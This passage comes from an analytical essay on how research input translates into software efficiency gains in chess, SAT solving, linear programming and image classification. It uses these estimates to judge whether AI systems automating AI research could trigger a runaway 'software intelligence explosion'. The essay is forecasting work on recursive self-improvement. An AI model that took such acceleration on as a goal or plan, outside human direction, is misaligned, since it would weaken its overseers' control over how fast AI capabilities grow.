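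The dates also don't match, which probably makes r too high. The 28% is an average over each family's history, which starts in 1940 at the earliest, while the figures for programmers start in 1970. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time, but the share fell in later decades. If most of the gains came early, efficiency grew more slowly than 28% a year for much of the time that the number of programmers was rising. An estimate for 1970 to 2014 alone could be well below 4, though the published medians aren't enough to work out how far.

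### What choosing the successful fields does to the average

Suppose there are ten fields, and research input grows by 7% a year in each. Efficiency doesn't change in five of them and grows by 28% a year in the others.

| | Efficiency growth | Input growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five flat fields | 0% | 7% | 0 |
| Each of the five improving fields | 28% | 7% | 4 |
| Average of all ten | 14% | 7% | 2 |

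If five of ten fields are improving, with an average return of 4, and the other five are flat, with a return of zero, the true average is 2. Someone looking for fields to study would probably find the improving ones, because they have competitions and published records, and report an average of 4. This selection doubles the estimate, but the true average is still above one. It would fall below one only if more than three quarters of the fields were flat.

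The published estimates leave less margin for selection bias. Erdil and colleagues' central estimates for chess, linear programming, image classification, Atari games and SAT solving average about 1.7. If there were also five overlooked fields with no returns, the average of all ten would be about 0.85.

The example assumes that researchers keep joining fields that make no progress, but they may instead join the improving ones. Suppose each of the ten fields starts with 10 researchers and the total grows by 7% a year, but the flat fields stay at 10 each. After 20 years there are 387 researchers, of whom 337 work in the five improving fields, or about 67 in each. The number of researchers in those fields has grown by 10% a year, so their true ratio is 2.8. Dividing by the total growth of 7% would give 4. For the flat fields, both growth rates are zero, so the ratio is undefined and an average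 over all ten has no clear meaning.

Whether flat algorithm families belong in the average depends on what the average is for. Eth and Davidson use the survey partly to guess how fast software might improve if AI shifted to a very different method. Nobody knows which kind of algorithm that would be, so the flat families belong in that average. They are less relevant to software that is already improving quickly, but they still matter because fast progress can end abruptly, as it did in 1982 for finding the consecutive entries in a list with the largest sum.

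### Choosing test problems afterwards

A researcher can choose a typical field and still measure it on unusual problems. This bias also usually raises r, because people like to illustrate progress with problems on which it was dramatic. Grace found faster progress in SAT solving on problems chosen afterwards than in competitions. The physics simulations Grace examined came from reports meant to show gains from software, and mixed-integer programming had attracted attention because of its speedups. Grace therefore recommends giving more weight to tests planned before the results were known.

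Linear programming shows how large the effect can be. In 2010, an American presidential advisory council wrote that in many areas better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors. According to Sherry and Thompson, its evidence was progress in linear programming solvers. The earlier draft quotes the example, which seems to be the production-planning problem that Bixby describes. Better algorithms made that problem about 43,000 times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003, or 71% a year, while Bixby's average over many problems was 51% a year. Using the single problem instead of the average would make r about 40% higher.

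Some ways of choosing problems lower r instead. The 50-fold figure for mixed-integer programs, for example, is based only on problems that both old and new solvers could finish.

The programs in a record can also be a biased sample. Statistical models like the one Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to image classifiers are meant to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation or data, but developers don't choose the size of a system at random. If those who train on the most data tend to have less efficient methods than others in the same year, the model underestimates the value of extra data and attributes too much of the improvement to progress over time. If they tend to have better methods, the model makes the opposite error.

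*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) checks such an estimate for language models with experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. In its first-pass result, the estimate overstated progress about ninefold, which would make r about nine times too high if the measure of research input were right. The error for image classifiers could be much smaller or have the opposite sign, because it depends on how developers chose network sizes.

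### Leaving out abandoned research

Unsuccessful research still took effort. Omitting it biases r only if the omitted share changes over time, and the direction of the bias depends on when the omitted work took place.

Leaving out early failures makes r too low. Bloom and colleagues included chip companies that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in their 1971 figures, so counting only Intel would miss nearly all of that year's research. The table below shows how much their estimate of research effort grew between 1971 and 2014 under different counts, and the r each implies if chip density grew by 35% a year.

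| Research counted | Growth in effort | Yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending, weighted by the share of their patents that concern chips | 8 times | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18 times | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26 times | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347 times | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Tracking only the company that came to lead the industry would give an r half the main estimate. Someone studying software research would make the same mistake by counting only the people working on today's leading method.

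Leaving out recent failures has the opposite effect. If a growing share of researchers work on ideas that fail and are never published, the author count rises more slowly than the effort, and r comes out too high. If people abandon a benchmark when progress stops, its record covers only the good years, which also raises r. But old programs are more likely to survive if they were good, which makes later progress look smaller, as may have happened in the SAT time-leap experiment.

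Nobody seems to have measured how much failed work is missing from the author counts in SAT solving, linear programming or image classification. This is less of a problem in chess, because Fishtest records tests of changes that failed as well as those that made Stockfish stronger.

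## Why the estimates lie near or above one

Usable records come mostly from fields that kept improving. This selection raises the average r but does not explain the value in each field. The table below lists the five fields for which Erdil and colleagues fitted the law of motion. They did not publish growth in the number of authors for the first four, so the table calculates input growth for those fields by dividing efficiency growth by the ratio.

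| Field | Efficiency growth a year | Input growth a year | Growth-rate ratio | Fitted r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solving | 35% | 8.3% (authors) | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Atari games (data efficiency) | 76% | 46% (authors) | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Image classification | 92% | 64% (authors) | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming | 11% | 7.3% (authors) | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
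| Chess | 55% | 23% (tests) | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |

Four of the five fitted values of r are above one. Epoch AI says that none of the four is above one by a statistically significant margin, although the 90% range for SAT solving lies wholly above one. The ranges for the other four fields include one. Chess has by far the best data, and its value is below one, but if the error in that estimate follows a bell curve, there is about a one-in-eight chance that r for chess is above one.

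Chess also has the second-highest growth-rate ratio and the lowest fitted value, so the method of estimation matters as well as the field.

### A single growth rate and a prior centred on one

Each estimate except the one for chess combines a single average growth rate with a prior that gives r a median of one. The table below shows how far, in doublings, each fitted value moved from the growth-rate ratio towards one. On this scale, 4 is twice as far from one as 2 is.

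| Field | Ratio | Fitted r | Share of the distance to one | Growth in authors over the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 82% | 4-fold |
| SAT solving | 4.17 | 3.54 | 11% | 6-fold |
| Atari games | 1.66 | 1.58 | 9% | 6-fold |
| Image classification | 1.45 | 1.44 | 2% | Almost 600-fold |

The prior lowered all four values, so it can't be the reason they are above one. It does explain why linear programming is so close to one. The prior had the most effect where the number of authors grew least. When input has grown only fourfold, average progress still depends heavily on how fast the field was moving at the start, so it provides little information about r.

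The centre of the prior matters mainly for linear programming. If it had been 0.32, the value for the American economy, and had pulled each estimate by the same share of the distance, the fitted value for linear programming would have been about 0.4, and the other three would have stayed between 1.4 and 3.1. This calculation is rough because the real update is not a simple average.

Relying on a single growth rate is a bigger problem than the prior. An average over ten or twenty years can't show whether progress was slowing, and the prior assumes that efficiency typically starts growing at its long-run pace. Chess is the only field with enough measurements to check this assumption, and there the growth-rate ratio was 2.9 times the fitted value of r. If the ratios for the other four fields overstate r by the same factor, r is about 1.4 for SAT solving and between 0.5 and 0.6 for the other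 three.

Chess may be an extreme case, because the jump in 2020 raised its average growth. Its lambda is also only 0.39, and the ratio is less reliable when lambda is small. Median lambdas in the other fields range from 1.26 to 2.14, which would make their ratios more reliable, but a single growth rate hardly constrains lambda.

### Slow growth in the number of authors

The number of SAT authors grows 8.3% a year, doubling about every eight years, and the number of linear programming authors grows 7.3% a year, doubling about every nine and a half. Software in either field has a ratio above one if its efficiency doubles faster than the field's number of authors. The number of authors grew much faster in research on image classifiers and Atari-playing agents, so image classifiers had to double their efficiency every 13 months to reach a ratio of one, and Atari agents every 18 months.

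The ranking of the fields also depends on the input counts. If input had grown by 20% a year in all five, SAT solving would rank fourth instead of first. The ratios would be 4.6 for image classification, 3.8 for Atari games, 2.8 for chess, 1.7 for SAT solving and 0.55 for linear programming.

The number of authors in SAT solving and linear programming grew about as fast as the number of American computer science degrees, so it may mostly reflect the expansion of universities and be a poor measure of the effort that went into solvers.

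Slow growth in the number of authors doesn't guarantee a ratio above one. Research input in the American economy grew even more slowly, but the ratio was only 0.27 because productivity grew more slowly than research input. The solvers differ from the economy mainly in how fast their efficiency grew, which the number of authors doesn't explain.

This explanation also does not fit the two machine-learning fields, where the number of authors grew by 46% and 64% a year and the ratios were still about 1.5. Fast progress may have attracted the authors, which would keep the rate of progress and the growth in authors close together whatever the true r.

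Doubts about input measures go beyond software. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2021 critique in which Alexey Guzey and others argued that the findings of Bloom and colleagues do not hold under reasonable changes to the input measure, especially for Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues think the weak link they found between American research input and productivity strengthens the criticism.

### Computing power as a missing input

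Counts of authors leave out the computers that researchers use, which improved enormously over the same decades. In the six areas that Grace surveyed in 2013, gains from software were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, though the data were noisy. For chess, Go and a set of physics simulations, software and hardware contributed about equally. For factoring large numbers, Grace couldn't separate the two contributions. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time behind the records also rose about 10,000-fold after 1990.

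Later measurements in the same fields are broadly similar. Counted in doublings, software gained 0.7 times as much as hardware in the linear programming tests by Koch and colleagues, and 1.3 times as much for mixed-integer programs. Software and hardware tied in the SAT time-leap experiment. In hippke's chess matches, software gained five doublings and hardware gained three.

In some examples, software's lead over hardware is larger. Grace quotes a report written to promote large-scale simulation. According to the report, faster computers alone would have sped up models of magnetic materials a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better theory and algorithms added a further factor of ten million.

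Robin Hanson, an economist, discussed this match on his blog, Overcoming Bias, shortly before Grace's report appeared. He found it odd because the two kinds of progress come from such different sources. Huge companies develop hardware through closely coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy one another. He considered four possible common causes:

- Both technologies are digital, which lets people reason about them formally. But many other digital technologies have not improved nearly as fast.
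- Both kinds of developer use software tools that keep getting better. But accounts of the two fields don't give these tools much weight.
- Better algorithms drive progress in hardware. This did not match what Hanson had heard about the industry.
- Better hardware drives progress in algorithms. There may always be plenty of decent ideas, most of which are hard to explore on the computers of the day.

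Hanson thought the last explanation fitted best. SAT research shows how this could work. Testing one version of a solver on 400 competition problems, allowing up to 5,000 seconds for each, can take 23 days on one processor core. A computer 25 times slower would need more than a year and a half. Researchers with the slower machine would have to try far fewer ideas, or try them on easier problems.

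Hanson later added a second way hardware could matter. People may already know of better algorithms whose overheads make them useless on small computers, and switch to them as computers grow. MapleSat19, the SAT solver that did poorly on the 1999 computer, may be an example. If Hanson is right, some of the measured progress needed little new research, and dividing it by the growth in authors overstates the return.

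His explanation can be tested. When he wrote, single processors were improving more slowly than before, while parallel hardware was still improving at its old pace. If hardware drives progress in algorithms, that progress should have slowed for sequential algorithms but not for parallel ones. The evidence from solvers is mixed. Linear programming software showed no significant improvement between 2004 and about 2015, but the sequential SAT solvers that Biere and colleagues reran kept improving up to 2022. Researchers can test a sequential solver on hundreds of problems at once, one per core, so parallel hardware can speed up the research even if the solver itself runs no faster.

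If Hanson is right, governments would do better to subsidise hardware research than algorithm research, and self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains. Epoch AI gives software's dependence on hardware as a reason not to treat its own estimates as strong evidence for runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list it as evidence against self-sustaining acceleration in AI.

### How much the missing computers could lower r

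If researchers and computing power count equally, the simplest formula for combined input is the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the square root of computing power. Combined input then grows at the average of their two growth rates. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses one to combine scientists with computing.

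Doubling both inputs doubles the combined input. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises it by half a doubling, so the return to labour alone is half the return to both. The table below applies this to three fields, but only as an illustration, because the equal weights are an assumption.

| | SAT solving | Linear programming | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth a year | 35% | 11% | 92% |
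| Growth in authors | 8.3% | 7.3% | 64% |
| Assumed growth in research compute | 35% | 15% | 122% |
| Growth in combined input | 22% | 11% | 93% |
| Ratio, counting authors only | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| Ratio, counting both inputs | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Return to labour alone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For SAT solving, the calculation uses the same two-year hardware doubling as the estimate of growth in software efficiency. For linear programming, it uses the 20-fold hardware gain that Koch and colleagues measured over two decades. The figure for image classification is a guess, half the growth rate of the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2018. If researchers bought more computers than these figures assume, research compute grew faster and the corrected values would be lower in all three cases.

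The result for SAT solving doesn't depend much on the disputed speed of the hardware. Because software and hardware tied, a lower estimate of hardware progress also lowers the estimate of software progress. If the newer computer ran solvers only 50 times as fast as the old one, hardware and software both improved by about 20% a year. The return to both inputs is then 1.4, and the return to labour alone is 0.7. With equal weights and a tie, the return to labour alone stays below one as long as the number of authors is growing.

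The weights matter much more. The return to labour alone exceeds one only if labour has a weight of more than 57% in SAT solving and more than 80% in linear programming. It may well have that much if the weights are based on spending, because a university group may spend far more on salaries than on computers. If computing had a weight of 10%, the return to labour alone would be about 2.9 for SAT solving and 1.2 for linear programming. Hanson's explanation implies that progress depends on computing much more than researchers' budgets suggest, and the correction is large only if that is true.

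The formula also assumes that researchers and computers can partly replace each other. The table below shows how the SAT result changes under other assumptions.

| How researchers and computers combine | Growth in combined input | Return to both inputs | Return to labour alone, with computing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research needs them in fixed proportions | 8.3% | 4.2 | Zero once computing runs short |
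| Equal weights | 22% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Either can easily replace the other | Approaches 35% | About 1.0 | Approaches 1.0 as labour grows |

If research needs researchers and computing in fixed proportions, the slower-growing input limits it. In SAT solving that was the number of authors, so the original ratio is correct for the past, but it would not hold if the number of researchers started growing faster than computing. If one input can easily replace the other, the faster-growing input dominates, which was computing in the period studied. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two conflicting estimates for AI companies, so it does not settle which assumption is right.

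Chess is a partial check, because its input is mostly computing and its fitted value is the lowest of the five. If the input to Stockfish research had grown as slowly as the number of SAT authors, the growth-rate ratio would be 6.6 instead of 2.4. But 2.4 is still above one, so counting computing does not fully explain the fitted value of 0.83. Most of the remaining difference comes from fitting the full record instead of using an average.

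### Returns may really be high

Software research may simply have high returns. One reason to think so is that software can be copied for free, so a whole field can immediately build on an improvement. For example, Stockfish adopted a network design from computer shogi. Software can also be tested cheaply and, as Hanson noted, analysed formally.

The best evidence comes from cases that avoid some of the problems above. Research on chip density had an r of about 5 in Bloom and colleagues' data. This estimate uses no prior and measures effort by companies' research spending, which pays for equipment as well as staff. The same group's method gives about 0.3 for the American economy, so it doesn't automatically produce values above one. But chips are hardware, and chip density is one of the cases that Guzey and others criticised most.

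Textbook algorithms are closer to the subject, and people can often design them without running experiments, so failing to count the computers used in research can't easily explain their gains. The ratio for the median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey was about 2 on problems with a million items, but only 0.9 on problems with a thousand. People solve larger problems partly because they have larger computers, so hardware affects this evidence too.

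Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They conclude that diminishing returns probably would not prevent runaway progress, though they stress that the data are limited. These estimates add little independent support, because two of the three areas are among the five fields above and the procedure is the same.

If returns to labour are high, adding researchers should speed up progress even when they share the same computers. In SAT solving, an r of 4.2 for labour alone means that doubling the number of researchers would eventually produce about four doublings of efficiency, compared with less than one if labour and computing have equal weights. If computers stopped improving while the number of researchers kept growing by 8% a year, high returns to labour would keep software progress going at nearly its old pace, whereas a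 dependence on computing would slow it sharply. If the prior or a poor author count explains the estimate, better data would change it, but we couldn't infer from either problem how progress responds to more researchers or slower computers.

These possibilities are hard to separate in the existing records, because researchers and computing power have usually grown together. The AI agents that Yu and colleagues used to improve SAT solvers added a great deal of both labour and computing. Fishtest may offer a better test if its logs record both how many people propose changes and how much computing each test uses. Someone could then fit the law of motion with labour and computing as separate inputs, though the fit would depend on periods when one grew and the other did not. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how far labour can replace computing.

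## Whether the estimates carry over to frontier language-model research

Forecasters use the returns measured in narrow fields to predict what would happen if AI systems took over research on frontier language models, the most capable text-based systems. Epoch AI, which gives chess the most weight, finds no strong evidence that software alone could drive runaway progress, but thinks accelerating growth is likely if the stock of computers also grows while AI systems do the research.

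Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, start from image classification, which they consider the most relevant of the five fields to leading AI systems. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates AI systems improving AI software while the hardware stays fixed. The return to research is one of the three parameters that determine its results.

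### From 1.4 to a range of 0.5 to 2

Eth and Davidson adjust the value for image classification in three steps.

| Step | Their adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | None | 1.4 |
| Techniques that add to gains in training | Up to 2 times higher | |
| New abilities | Up to 2 times higher | About 1 to 4 |
| Fixed stock of computers | Roughly halved | About 0.5 to 2 |

The first increase covers what developers do after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools, as well as ways of running a model faster. These gains multiply with gains in training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques like these often improved efficiency more than fivefold on particular tasks, and occasionally about a hundredfold.

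This evidence supports less than a doubling of r. A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings, while the training efficiency of image classifiers doubled about 13 times in a decade. One fivefold gain would raise the total number of doublings, and r, by about 17%, and one hundredfold gain would raise them by about 50%. To double r, these techniques would have to improve as fast as training efficiency did, about 10,000-fold in ten years. Counting the people who developed them as extra research input would lower r.

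The increase for new abilities is based on less data. Eth and Davidson point out that most of AI's growing economic value has come from systems doing new things, not from doing old things more cheaply. Their examples include training on human feedback, which turned programs that imitate internet text into useful assistants. They count an improvement in ability as one doubling if it raises the research output of AI systems as much as a doubling of efficiency would, but nobody has measured that equivalence. The 1.4 also already includes some of the gain, because developers often get new abilities by using the computation they save for a bigger model.

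Ho and Whitfill think ability could raise or lower the estimate. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would contribute little to research, so greater intelligence may help far more than greater numbers. But if researchers measured progress by intelligence instead of efficiency, it would probably look much slower, and r would be lower.

The final step halves the estimated range for r because improving computers helped past researchers. Eth and Davidson add that researchers with fixed hardware would have fewer easy discoveries to make, since each new scale of computing makes some methods worth trying for the first time. Halving r is equivalent to giving labour and computing equal weight in research, as in the earlier correction for hardware.

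The final range extends proportionally as far above one as below it. Eth and Davidson still think runaway progress is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

They also consider training time. Training a frontier model can take months, whereas a new version of a chess program or SAT solver is ready almost immediately. They answer that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, with a 30-fold gain, a developer could cut a run from 60 days to 20 and still train a model with ten times the effective computation. They expect long training runs to delay runaway progress but not prevent it.

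### Predicting one narrow field from the others

Before asking whether the narrow fields predict r for language models, we can check how well they predict one another. The table below shows each field's r as predicted by the geometric mean of the other four, which treats 0.5 and 2 as equally far from 1.

| Field | Prediction from the other four | Fitted r | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1.7 | 0.83 | Prediction 2.1 times too high |
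| Linear programming | 1.6 | 1.08 | 1.5 times too high |
| Image classification | 1.5 | 1.44 | Almost exact |
| Atari games | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.1 times too low |
| SAT solving | 1.2 | 3.54 | 3.0 times too low |

The five values have a geometric mean of about 1.5 and a geometric standard deviation of about 1.7. If a sixth field came from the same population, and the logarithms of r were normally distributed, its value would have a 90% chance of being between about 0.4 and 5, and about a 27% chance of being below one.

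Some of this spread is measurement error, so the true returns may vary less from field to field. Errors that affect every field equally do not show up in the spread. If every estimate were twice the true return because it left out computing power, the geometric mean of the true returns would be about 0.74, and the chance of a sixth value below one would rise to about 68%.

The two machine-learning fields have similar values, 1.44 and 1.58, but this is only weak evidence that the value for language models is close to theirs. The uncertainty on each value is much larger than the gap between the two, and one measures computation while the other measures data. Ho and Whitfill's direct estimate for language models, based on counts of published papers, is about 1.9, well inside the range predicted for a sixth field.

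### Gains that appear only on bigger computers

Frontier AI companies train each generation of models with much more computation than the last, so their task grows with their computing power, while the tasks in the narrow fields stay fixed.

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others, which found that the efficiency of pretraining (the main phase of training on large amounts of text) rose 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the growth-rate ratio is about 0.8 at frontier scale and 0.4 at small scale.

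Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model, in which the ability of an AI system is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training computation and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing, because the computers are too small to exploit the better algorithms. If real progress worked this way, automated research on a fixed stock of computers would soon stall, whatever r had been while the computers were growing.

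They also give the counterargument that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because that is where they were looking. A company that didn't expect to get bigger computers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do now. The historical record can't show how well that search would go.

The same pattern appears in the narrow fields, as the matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 showed. This makes these fields better guides to frontier research while computing power is growing, but worse guides to the fixed-hardware case, where the threshold for returns is one.

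### Better data as a source of progress

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress in AI may come from better data, and much of the measured efficiency gain may come from scaling up a few methods that work best on large models. The ImageNet record uses a fixed set of training images, so it includes little progress from better data. Chess is a closer match, because Stockfish's networks learn from positions scored by another engine.

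If progress comes from data, the number of researchers is a poor measure of input. Input would also include the people whom companies pay to write and check training examples. If that spending grew faster than the number of researchers, the estimates of r would be too high. Cunningham and colleagues report that few estimates of this spending exist. They think filtering pretraining text gives a one-time gain, while the data used in later training may be easier to expand and to automate. AI systems already help produce such data, so dependence on data would not necessarily stop the feedback loop.

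### Unpublished work and much larger teams

Frontier companies publish only part of their research, so counting papers on language models misses many of the people who train them. Counting a company's staff misses the academics whose ideas it uses. Ho and Whitfill think that including academia would probably raise r, because research input there has grown more slowly than at AI companies. However, academic ideas may often fail at frontier scale, in which case they should carry less weight. Research input is also hard to count for linear programming, where some solvers are developed commercially, so the estimates from narrower fields don't avoid this problem.

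Automated research could also involve a far larger workforce than any narrow field has had. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough computers to train a frontier model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, and they expect the number to reach millions within a few years. The number of authors grew fastest in image classification, and even there a 600-fold increase took ten years.

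A sudden thousandfold increase in research input would multiply the pace of progress by 32 if lambda is 0.5, and by about 16,000 if lambda is the 1.4 that Chan and colleagues use. The second figure is hard to believe, because experiments take time to finish and some ideas depend on the results of others. Ho and Whitfill note that the law of motion has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can achieve, but this model is harder to estimate from data. The records from these narrow fields are therefore a weak guide to the first months of automated research, even if the r estimated from them is right in the long run.

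### Can more researchers make up for fixed computing power?

Experiments use far more computing power at frontier companies than in the narrow fields. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. The return to labour alone therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can substitute for computing power.

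Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates come from the choices that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as expected if computing and labor can easily replace each other. This gave one of the two estimates, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

The estimate of about zero comes from measuring computing by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive, but the number of experiments per employee barely changed in response.

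Whitfill and Wu prefer the second version, but it has a serious weakness. They had one figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, so the estimate of zero rests partly on an assumption about the quantity it was supposed to measure.

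The disagreement matters because the condition for runaway progress on fixed computers changes with the elasticity:

- Above one, AI researchers can replace computing, and r must be above one.
- At exactly one, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above one.
- Below one, computing eventually limits research, and progress accelerates only if beta is negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. The fitted beta for chess is positive, at about 0.48.

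Ho and Whitfill work out the middle case with figures from OpenAI. They use continuous growth rates of 130% a year for computing, 85% for staff and 110% for the efficiency of language-model training. They give computing a weight of two thirds, based on wider definitions of research spending and on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. Combined input then grew by about 115% a year, so r is about 0.96. Automation would expand only the labour part, which has a weight of one third, so the relevant return is about 0.32. Their other estimates, which are based on paper counts, also fall below one when divided by three.

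Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If researchers could train a system as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that scale. If the computation needed for an experiment falls as fast as the computation needed for AI labour, doubling efficiency doubles both inputs, and the condition is again that r must be above one. They add that researchers could learn more from small experiments, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI systems could also check experiments for errors before running them and stop each one as soon as it had given a result.

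This reply is only partly convincing, because experiments became cheaper in the past too. If better software helped researchers run more experiments during the years of the record, that help has already raised the measured r. Adding it again would count it twice. The reply therefore works only to the extent that experiments would get cheaper faster than before. With the weights above,

effective r = r × (1/3 + 2/3 × s)

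where s is the share of each efficiency gain that goes into cheaper experiments beyond what already happened in the past.

| Measured r | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (OpenAI's inputs) | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.44 (image classification) | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| 1.9 (highest of Ho and Whitfill's estimates) | 0.63 | 1.27 | 1.9 |

There is good reason to expect s to be above zero. AI companies have used much of their efficiency gain to enlarge their models, and experiments grew with the models. If their computing power were fixed, they could stop enlarging models and run more experiments instead. But s can reach 1 only if all the savings went into bigger experiments before and none did afterwards. Keeping models at one size would also give up the gains that appear only at larger scale.

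### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a record of progress in language-model training that resembles the Stockfish data. Contestants use eight graphics processors to train a small language model as fast as possible to a fixed score at predicting text. The research organisation METR (2026) reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, so efficiency doubled about every four and a half months.

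The history of early records in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) shows how quickly the gains per record shrank.

| Records | Improvements | Training time | Speedup | Average speedup per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 45 to 7.8 minutes | 5.8 times | 21% |
| 10 to 77 | 67 | 7.8 to 1.43 minutes | 5.5 times | 2.6% |

There is no yearly count of effort, but the number of improvements can serve as a crude measure of accumulated research. It grew from 9 to 76, or 3.1 doublings, while efficiency doubled about 2.4 times, which gives an r of about 0.8. This assumes the research began with the contest. If earlier work was equivalent to another 20 improvements, accumulated effort grew from 29 to 96, and r is about 1.4.

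The contestants built on earlier work. METR classified each record by the origin of its idea. Techniques taken directly from published papers and software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques for 3-fold, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6-fold. An estimate that counted only the contestants' effort would credit them with gains from a backlog of other people's research, as happened with mixed-integer solvers in the late 1990s.

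In a second analysis, METR (2026) estimated how much labour each further gain takes. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, and a language model that judged the submissions gave a similar figure. The labour needed per 1% appears to have stayed steady since January 2025, which surprised METR. If it was constant, beta was zero and r had no finite value over that period. Two interviews and a language model's judgements aren't enough to establish that it was constant, and the records leave out ideas that failed.

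The estimate of r also depends on how efficiency is measured. METR cites two estimates of progress since the original GPT-2 of 2019, a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware and a roughly 75-fold reduction in cost. Measured in doublings, the cost reduction is about a third smaller than the speedup, and so is any r calculated from it. Within the contest, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI systems to estimate how many arithmetic operations each record needed, and found that savings in operations closely followed the gains in training time.

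Some of these improvements carry over to larger models. The Muon optimizer, a method of adjusting a network during training, came from the contest's third record, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted it. But the contest model has only 124 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, compared with 100 billion or more in frontier models. Methods that help only small models would raise the contest's r without improving frontier research.

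### AI systems as the researchers

Every estimate of r from a narrow domain describes what happened when more people worked on a problem. Using these estimates to predict the returns to automated research assumes that more AI labour would have the same effect.

METR tested this on the speedrun by comparing what people and AI agents achieve with the same budget. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people overtake agents. Human progress is roughly linear, at a 1% gain per $2,500 of labour. An agent may do better at first, but its progress flattens once it has found the improvements within its reach. Running the agent again doesn't help much, because it tends to find the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues call this the apple-picking model.

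As of July 2026, the horizons were between $0 and $3,000 in runs that cost more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only improvements that disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real ones, though METR judged them small next to what people had spent on the problem. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR had given the agents more computers than they could use efficiently. The agents that rewrote SAT solvers also improved them quickly at first and then more slowly.

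While agents plateau like this, doubling their number helps much less than doubling the number of human researchers, so an r measured on people overstates the feedback from automation. If agents could find every kind of improvement that people find, the plateau would disappear and the r measured on people would become more relevant. METR also points out that it tested only agents working alone, so its results leave out any gain from agents helping people.

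Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop at frontier companies. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × increase in research effort per unit of ability × increase in ability from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because training efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate that it rises 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive.

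Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain from AI is no more than 9% for each point a model's score rises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI assistance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

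The narrow fields can stand in for the first quantity, since a higher return to research lowers the gain needed from each point.

| Source of r | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 19% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 14% |
| Image classification | 1.44 | 11% |
| Atari games | 1.58 | 10% |
| SAT solving | 3.54 | 4% |

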